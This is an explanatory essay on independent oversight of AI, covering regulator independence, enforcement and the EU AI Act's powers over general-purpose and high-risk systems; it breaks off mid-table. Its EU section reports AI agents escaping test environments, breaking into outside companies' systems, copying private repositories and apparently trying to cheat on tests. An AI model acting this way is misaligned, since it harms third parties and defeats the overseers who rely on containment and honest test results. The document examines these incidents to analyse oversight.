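# Independent Oversight of AI: What Existing Frameworks Provide and What a Complete Architecture Requires

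## What makes oversight independent and enforceable

Independent oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the scrutiny of those who build and use powerful AI by a body that they cannot appoint, dismiss, silence, or deprive of money or information. Banks, airlines and drug makers have had outside overseers for generations. Most AI companies have not, and governments are still working out who should oversee them and with what powers. Governments also use AI, so they too raise the question of who should oversee them.

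The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, from writing software to summarising a contract, and other firms build products on it. California's legislature defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train frontier models, and nearly all are American or Chinese. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the position of every other jurisdiction, which must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

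Training determines much of what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it, and the result carries over to every product built on the model. Governments' worries include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Some of this has already happened. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, reported nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people.

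The developer knows its model best, but it loses money and ground to rivals whenever it waits. Anthropic's safety policy of 2023 to 2025 contained a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place. The company all but dropped the pledge in February 2026, and its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board cites this as proof that companies keep their own rules only when convenient. A kinder reading is that the chief scientist described the competition accurately, which strengthens the case for an outside judge because even a well-meaning company would face the same pressure.

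Governments have their own interests. They buy AI, use it on their citizens and in war, and can punish a supplier who objects. According to the same essay, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators saw the label as political retaliation.

Critics who agree on the problem propose different remedies. The essayist wants a layer of oversight outside both companies and the state. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), former communications regulator Tom Wheeler and former antitrust chief Bill Baer ask who is in charge of those in charge, and answer that it should be an expert federal agency. Whether such an agency could be independent of the government that creates it depends on its design.

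### Six jobs, shared among several bodies

Oversight consists of six jobs: setting rules, obtaining information, testing, deciding, punishing and hearing appeals. American aviation divides them among several bodies. Congress passes the statutes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the detailed rules. Airlines and manufacturers must give the FAA records, and its inspectors can also check on site. Manufacturers test a new aircraft under FAA supervision. The FAA then decides whether the aircraft may fly, can ground it later, and can seek fines or suspend a licence. A pilot who loses a licence can appeal to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and then to a federal court.

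The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot order an airline or the FAA to change anything; it can only publish its findings and make recommendations. It is separate from the FAA because a bad FAA rule or a missed inspection may have caused the crash, and an agency investigating its own mistake has reasons not to find it. Nonbinding recommendations can still work. According to a figure cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), 82 percent of NTSB recommendations led to safety improvements the board found acceptable.

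One agency can do several jobs without much harm, as the FAA does. Combining roles becomes harmful when people test their own work, or when the official who imposed a penalty also hears the appeal. In AI, self-testing is the norm. Schwab and colleagues collected 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, counting each rule or recommendation in a law, guideline, strategy or bill as one provision. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party. Some offer a choice and are counted in both groups.

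### Six questions about independence

For any body that claims to oversee AI, six questions bring out how far it depends on the people it oversees:

1. Who appoints its head, and who can remove that person?
2. Who pays for it?
3. To whom does it report?
4. What may it inspect?
5. May it publish what it finds?
6. What ties do its staff have to those they oversee?

Political scientists have measured several of these. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) scored 106 regulators in seventeen European countries from 0 to 1 on the rules in their statutes. Each score is the average of five equally weighted dimensions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, relations with government and parliament, control over money and organisation, and regulatory powers. For the agency head's term, more than eight years scores 1.00 and four years scores 0.40. For dismissal, a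 rule that allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, and one that leaves it to the appointer's discretion scores 0. No regulator scored above 0.83, and about a fifth scored 0 because a ministry regulated the sector directly.

The scores also varied by subject, with regulators of telecommunications and electricity scoring about twice as high as those responsible for food safety, medicines and the environment. Gilardi argues that governments make regulators independent when they need investors to trust a promise, since investors are unlikely to fund a power grid if next year's minister can change the terms. A second motive is to stop political opponents from undoing a policy after an election. The need to reassure investors is weaker where regulation aims to protect the public, as most AI oversight does, so legislators may feel little pressure to make an AI regulator independent.

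Gilardi's index measures only independence from politicians, so it gives full marks to an agency funded by fees from the industry it regulates. For AI, independence from the companies matters as much. A levy that the law requires every developer to pay is a fairly safe source of funding, but an overseer is at risk if a single company can stop paying. Meta, for instance, is the sole contributor to the trust that funds its Oversight Board. Even a Just Security article defending the board counts this as a vulnerability.

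Averaging is the other weakness, as the power of removal shows. On 5 May 2025 President Trump fired the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, more than a year and a half before his term ended. The law allowed removal only for cause, and according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner the president gave no reason. In March 2026 the White House removed another member, Todd Inman, this time citing reports of alcohol use on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB board member fired over reports of misconduct and misuse of resources*. Fortune (2026) reports that such dismissals were extremely unusual before 2025.

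On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had lawfully fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent, WYSU's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that Congress may no longer restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies. The Court reasoned that the president must control the FTC because it exercises executive power. A federal AI regulator able to fine companies or stop a model would also exercise executive power, so on this reasoning Congress could not protect its head from dismissal. The central bank may be a partial exception. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme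 Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a separate, narrow decision the same day in favour of a Federal Reserve official whom the administration had not allowed to argue her case.

In Gilardi's index, moving from protected tenure to dismissal at will for both the head and the board lowers an agency's score by less than 0.05 points, if the six items within a dimension count equally. Yet a head who fears dismissal may hesitate to use any of the other powers. Hanretty and Koop (2011) had broader doubts about indices of this kind. In *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, they rebuilt the measure with data on 175 agencies, treating independence as a quality that can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from many indicators. The six questions are more useful when considered separately, because one bad answer can cancel five good ones.

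Ordinary regulators often lack strong safeguards of independence. In the survey of regulators summarised by Commbox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, 88 percent are funded one year at a time, which gives whoever writes the budget an annual chance to pressure them. The executive appoints the head in most cases, and parliament does so in 15 percent. More than half place no limits on where professional staff worked before or may work afterwards. Ties to industry are hard to judge because they also bring expertise. John DeLeeuw, who joined the NTSB in March 2026, had been managing director of safety and efficiency at American Airlines. He knows how an airline manages risk, but some of his cases may concern his former employer.

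Gilardi gave the highest scores for independence to agencies with no obligations to government or parliament, but it would be a problem if a body with power over a major industry answered to nobody. A reasonable compromise is to require the body to report to parliament but give ministers no power to overturn its decisions.

This literature pays too little attention to inspection and publication, which matter in AI because the evidence is on company servers. Schwab and colleagues found risk-assessment provisions, but fewer than a quarter of them require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Publication can partly make up for missing powers. For example, Meta does not have to follow its Oversight Board's general recommendations, but the board tracks how the company responds and publishes its assessment. OpenAI's internal Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, does not publish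 its decisions.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence in law does not guarantee that a regulator will act independently. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compares the formal and actual independence of sixteen European regulators. Its measure of actual independence draws on how often people move between an agency and politics or industry, how often the two sides meet, who influences the budget and how partisan the nominations are. The paper found no statistically significant link between the two scores, and the formal score accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator acted more independently than its statute would suggest, and Sweden's acted less so. A test with only sixteen cases could have missed a moderate link, but the result still suggests that a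 well-drafted law is not enough to make a regulator independent.

An agency's independence in practice can differ from its independence in law for several reasons. No legislature can spell out every duty in advance, and whoever fills in the rest gains influence. Governments also tend to put more party allies in charge of agencies that have more legal independence, which restores some of the governments' control. Older agencies tend to be more independent of politicians in practice. Regulators that work closely with their counterparts abroad tend to be more independent of industry, perhaps because they have other sources of expertise and allies in a dispute.

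Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, or those who appoint it. The best-known version of the theory is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries end up steering their regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti found this too pessimistic as a general law. The regulators they studied were neither systematically controlled by politicians nor systematically captured by industry, and those closer to politicians tended to be further from companies, since an agency cannot serve both. This last finding may fit AI poorly, because a government that wants its national AI companies to win a race wants much the same thing as those companies.

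An independent regulator also has to be competent. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent and had wide powers and more than 2,500 staff, but it did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### From advice to halting power

A rule is enforceable to the extent that anyone who breaks it faces a consequence they cannot refuse. The instruments of AI oversight can be roughly ranked by how enforceable they are.

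| Rung | What follows if a developer ignores it | The developer's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Possibly some embarrassment | Disregard it |
| Public promise | Lost reputation | Rewrite the promise |
| Contract | A lost sale or a claim for damages | Decline to sign, or leave |
| Fine | A payment that courts can compel | Pay and carry on |
| Halting power | Delay, restriction or withdrawal of the model | Win an appeal |

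Anthropic's pledge was a public promise, and the company abandoned it by publishing a new version. Contracts are harder to abandon, but they have limits. Japan's government sets testing requirements for the generative AI it buys, but they bind only companies that want to sell to it. Meta has agreed to obey its Oversight Board on individual cases, so it reversed its removal of a Taiwanese government anti-scam video when the board overruled it. Halting power is legal authority to delay, restrict or withdraw a model against its developer's wishes. It is the only form of enforcement that a developer cannot get past by accepting the penalty and carrying on.

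A document's legal form can mislead readers about its rung. An interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese firms understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued AI guidance that is formally soft law, but a bank that disregards it risks losing its licence. Advice is influential when the adviser also holds a higher rung, or is known to have influence over somebody who does.

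### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that calculates only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from the breach. With *p* for the probability of detection, *F* for the fine and *G* for the gain, the condition is

*p* × *F* > *G*.

A fine deters a breach when the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the developer gains, reasoning that goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. For a developer with a yearly turnover of 20 billion euros, a fine of 3 percent of turnover, the sort of percentage the EU uses, would be 600 million euros. If the regulator has a 20 percent chance of detecting the breach, the expected cost is 0.2 × 600 million, or 120 million euros. That is a little over two days of sales, and any breach worth more would still be profitable. To deter a breach worth 300 million, the authorities would have to raise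 the chance of detection above 50 percent or the fine above 7.5 percent of turnover.

Better detection thus deters breaches just as a bigger fine does, but legislators have neglected it. Of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. Of the rest, most leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent (about eight prohibitions) name an outside monitor.

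The simple formula leaves out several factors. After detecting a breach, a regulator must still prove it and survive an appeal. If it succeeds half the time, the expected cost in the example falls to 60 million euros. A five-year delay also weakens a fine's effect, while lawsuits and lost customers add to the cost of a breach. Turnover is a poor measure for a young company with small sales and a very high valuation, and the executives who make the decision seldom pay the fine themselves. The company may also gain a lead over rivals, and nobody can estimate the value of that lead with confidence.

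The formula also treats *p* and *F* as separate, although heavy penalties can make companies hide what they know. For that reason, India's AI guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents where reporting carries no threat of penalty. A fine of any size comes too late when the harm is irreversible, which is the main argument for giving overseers halting power.

### Who holds the powers in twenty jurisdictions

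The mapping by Schwab and colleagues gives the broadest evidence so far, for states outside the United States and China, on how often the people who understand AI also hold power over it. They studied twenty "AI middle powers", places that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. An AI model helped extract provisions, a researcher checked each one against the original, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The team found 101 instruments with 382 provisions, and recorded 205 confirmed absences where a completed search found nothing. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

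The texts name 144 governance actors, mostly ministries and sector regulators. Only 31 were created specifically for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that have since acquired an AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies whose work touches on AI without such a mandate. Overall, 48 percent of the actors hold enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 created for AI do, compared with nearly three in five of the older bodies. One of those four, a Kenyan commissioner's office, exists only in a bill.

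The older bodies can oversee AI only within their original remits. A financial supervisor can discipline the banks it licenses, but not the company that trained the model those banks use. There may be no duty to report an AI failure that doesn't cause a data breach, an outage or a suspicious transaction.

The study has limits that bear on this result. The team coded the powers that the texts grant each body, but did not check whether the body has the staff or money to use them, or who appoints or can dismiss its head. The sample is not representative and leaves out defence and national security. The categories also come partly from the EU's own AI Act, which favours the EU in the comparison. Even so, of the eleven jurisdictions that have a body with a mandate to evaluate AI, only the EU has one with the power to act on what it finds, the European Commission's AI Office.

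## How the EU AI Act supervises general-purpose models

Under the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission supervises companies that develop general-purpose models. The Commission, the EU's executive, does this through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, fine developers and order a model off the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the rules cover anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. That includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already answering the office's questions about AI agents that escaped from tests.

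### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to certification firm Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission could not penalize violations until a year later.

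Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Systemic risk roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the capabilities or reach of the most advanced models. A model is legally presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The Commission can add other models based on criteria such as the number of registered users. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on.

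The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. That detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

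Under the safety chapter, a developer must have qualified outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for twenty working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, it must justify the omission in its model report to the AI Office.

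The exception for similar models gives the developer considerable discretion, because the developer makes the comparison. The exception for failed searches made sense when few organisations could test frontier models, and it should become harder to invoke as more organisations become able to do so. Even when neither exception applies, the developer chooses the evaluator, who may hope for another contract, so the code brings in outside experts but does not make them independent of the company.

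### From a warning to an order

A case can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can send the office an alert about a model, with reasons and supporting facts. The Commission may then request information, run an evaluation, demand changes or classify the model as a systemic risk, but it does not have to. It can also act without an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if a third of its members support the request.

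The European Commission usually starts by requesting documents or information under Article 91 of the Act. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and specify the fines for false or incomplete answers. Refusing to answer is itself an offence, so a developer cannot protect itself by withholding evidence of another breach.

The Commission can test the model under Article 92 if documents do not settle the matter or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk directly. Earlier in 2026, outside access was still voluntary. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that such access would "become mandatory" in August where necessary (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

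Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, the European Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), and the servers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission's testers can have every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also tell the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do, which could otherwise let the company watch the examination and prepare its answers.

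The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous twelve months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment, which makes the testing considerably more independent than under the code of practice.

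Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with its basic duties. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can require measures to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make promises from those talks binding. Although the article uses the word "request" for these measures, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

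Oddly, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation, but it can order the much harsher step of withdrawing the model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". Proportionality is a general requirement of EU law, though, so judges would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power appears in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under provisions of the Act on arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that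 Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and no court has had to decide the question.

These powers amount to halting power, but only over the European market. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could keep training it in California and selling it in Asia. If the developer had released the weights for anyone to download, copies would stay in circulation in Europe too.

### Fines, hearings and the Court

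Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the maximum is normally 10 percent of turnover. Whether 3 percent deters a large developer depends on the chance of detection and how much it would gain from the breach.

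Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its defence. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It also gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. If they accept confidentiality terms, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. For other measures, developers have the procedural rights that EU product law gives manufacturers, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These include a chance to comment before an order takes effect, unless the matter is urgent.

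A company can appeal a Commission decision to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and it can annul other decisions if they are unlawful. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so a developer that wants to keep selling in the meantime must persuade the Court to suspend it. The appeal is the only stage that the Commission does not control. The Commission writes the detailed procedure, gathers the information, runs the tests, interprets the results and sets the penalty.

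The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other formal step restarts the clock, up to a total of ten years, and the clock stops while a case is before the Court. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case. If a developer replaces a model within months, a decision could easily arrive after the model has left the market.

### The first requests and the escaped agents

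The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests. He found the office very cooperative before August, and he reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have checked whether their models qualify, prepared their documents and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

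Virkkunen described the first requests in two speeches in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

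In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test the models were taking. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls and copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had warned over 100 organisations about possible intrusions by its agents.

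Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and initially found three incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July and told the organisations about the incidents four days later.

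Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to the Euronews report that Constantin relays, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents. Faisal dates these requests to 14 October, which would make them separate from the August round. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

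On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far the Commission has neither opened proceedings nor found a breach.

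### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

The companies have a serious legal defence because Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission has jurisdiction over them.

According to Faisal, Commission officials look instead at a test's effects, and think the exemption stops protecting the test once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for example to Hugging Face's users in the EU. This view fits the exemption's purpose, which is to leave researchers alone while their work stays in the laboratory, but the Act's wording supports it less. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as something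 a developer sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape is hard to fit into that definition.

The Commission could also avoid the problem for some models, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's flagship was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, its developer already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and a later test does not cancel that duty. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report similarly suggests that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Anthropic's unreleased model is the hardest case for the Commission because it had never been on any market.

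Developers also use models internally without selling them, including to help build the models' successors. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If the Act applies only on release, the AI Office cannot supervise the most capable models while developers use them only internally.

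The dispute arises because the Act uses different terms for systems and models. It covers an AI *system*, meaning a model together with the software and permissions that make it usable, as soon as someone "puts it into service", which includes the developer's own use. For a general-purpose *model*, the Act refers only to "placing on the market", so a literal reader could conclude that a model nobody sells is exempt.

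Pistillo's strongest argument against this conclusion has four steps:

1. A model is of little use to a company's staff until engineers connect it to tools, data and an interface, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. The company puts that system into service when its staff start using it.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that a developer builds into its own system and puts into service counts as placed on the market.
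4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to it.

Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that guide judges but create no duties. Under the same recital, however, the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exception covers a model that only assists its own researchers. The Commission could answer that building the next model is essential for a company whose product is AI models.

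Pistillo's reading also applies only where there is some link to the EU, such as staff in a European office who use the system or its output. A model used only by a team in San Francisco may have no such link.

Developers could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between scientific research and research aimed at a product. On that reading, a small model that researchers train to study how neural networks compute would be exempt, but a system that finds and patches weaknesses in a commercial model would not. The distinction is unclear because a discovery from pure research can end up in the next product.

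Pistillo thinks the provisions together cover most internal use, but still calls the question open. It will probably stay open until the Court rules on it. The Commission would therefore do better to build its first case on a model that was already on sale, where it can avoid the exemption.

### How independent the AI Office is

The AI Office is well protected from the companies it supervises. No developer appoints its staff, pays for it or can refuse it information without risking a fine. The office is less independent of politics, because it is part of the Commission's technology department, DG CONNECT, rather than an agency with its own head and legal identity. The Commission appoints the office's director and can move that official to another post. The director answers to the head of the department, then to Virkkunen, and finally to the college of 27 commissioners, which holds the power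 to fine. National governments nominate the commissioners, but the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can dismiss the college only as a whole, so it cannot remove one commissioner over a single case.

The college also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies the office supervises are based. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Commissioners considering a fine on OpenAI would also have to consider tariffs on European cars. There is no public evidence that trade has influenced an AI Act decision, and the Google fine suggests that the Commission does not always give way. Researchers and campaign groups were still worried, and before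 August they wrote to the Commission's president urging her to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve".

The EU budget funds the office, which protects it from industry influence but leaves it short of staff. Stan reported in July 2026 that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Two days later, Soares counted 38 of the office's 145 staff in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the 2027 budget negotiations. A team of this size cannot recheck 141,006 test runs by hand. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

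The office can inspect almost anything but publishes little. None of the implementing regulation's fifteen articles requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, and several protect business secrets. Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests in Dublin, and the public learned from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Some secrecy is reasonable during an inquiry, particularly when the evidence describes ways to break into computers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission is investigating carefully or has quietly put the investigation aside.

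The scientific panel offsets some of this. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and most work in universities. They nominated their own chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about losses of control over models. The founding rules, on EUR-Lex, provide for public declarations of interest. But the Commission selected the members, decides who gets a second term, and can leave an alert from the panel unanswered.

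Experts also tend to have ties to the industry. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models in cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic. People with that experience know what to look for, and developers could more easily mislead a panel that excluded all of them. Publicly declaring these ties is a sensible safeguard when members give advice. For evaluations of a developer's model, the Commission should strictly apply its twelve-month check on contracts.

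### Inside the Commission or outside it

Keeping the AI Office in the Commission has practical advantages. The Commission has decades of experience in fining large companies and defending the fines in court, while a small new agency would have to gain that experience while regulating some of the richest companies in the world. The Commission also has enough political influence to enforce a decision that angers the US government. Setting up an agency would require new legislation, and the powers that took effect in August might go unused during the move.

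EU constitutional law is another obstacle. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court held that European institutions may not delegate wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. It has since relaxed this rule. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions for using that power. Legislators could probably let an agency order a model's withdrawal on similar terms, but they would have to define the danger much more precisely than Article 93 does.

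The case for a separate agency rests on conflicts of interest inside the Commission. One is that a commissioner may want to drop a case for the sake of a trade deal. Another is that the AI Office promotes the industry it supervises. It has invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of EU-supported innovation hubs. An agency could have a director with a fixed term, its own budget line and a duty to publish. Legal separation would not guarantee independent behaviour, as Gilardi and Maggetti's comparison of European regulators showed, but a commissioner who wanted to drop a case would have to do so openly.

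EU medicines regulation offers a middle option, in which the European Medicines Agency assesses a new drug and publishes its scientific opinion, and the Commission then takes the legal decision. If the scientific panel or a small agency published its findings on frontier models in the same way, the Commission would keep its power to fine providers and have models withdrawn, and *Meroni* would be much less of an obstacle. The Commission could still decide not to act on a dangerous model, but its decision would go against a published opinion.

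## How the EU AI Act checks high-risk systems

The AI Office supervises models, but people mostly encounter AI in systems that companies have built for a particular purpose, such as choosing whom to interview for a job. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it serves a purpose where errors can harm safety or rights. Makers do most of the checks on these systems themselves, and national authorities can inspect them once they are on the market.

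The Act identifies high-risk systems with two lists. Annex III covers stand-alone uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, biometrics, policing and migration. Annex I covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices. AI in these products is generally high-risk if safety depends on it and the product needs outside certification. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that a system's class depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list, and much less on how likely or severe the harm is.

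### A hiring tool from design to sale

A tool that ranks job applicants for employers is high-risk because Annex III covers employment. A maker can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. A maker that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Legislators rejected the proposal, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, so authorities can still see who has claimed the exemption.

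The duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027. The company must identify how its tool could harm people, for example by marking down women who took career breaks, and test whether its remedies work. It must check its training data for bias and write a technical file that lets an inspector judge the tool. The tool must keep logs and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The company must give employers instructions, and a person must be able to understand a ranking and override it.

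The next step is the conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the maker of a hiring tool carries out this assessment without any outside body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical file against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

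The declaration makes a self-certifying company legally responsible, and authorities can ask for the file for ten years. But the company designs and runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. Legislators initially limited outside certification largely to products because certifiers had little experience with other kinds of AI. The Commission can extend outside certification to hiring tools without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough certifiers.

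Once the tool is on sale, the company must monitor its performance and report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring qualifies. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether the tool rejects older people more often, because they see only one decision. The company and the employer can check for this pattern, but both have reasons not to.

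### When an outside certifier must take part

A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has authorised to certify products before sale. The type of high-risk system determines whether a notified body must take part in checking it.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The maker |
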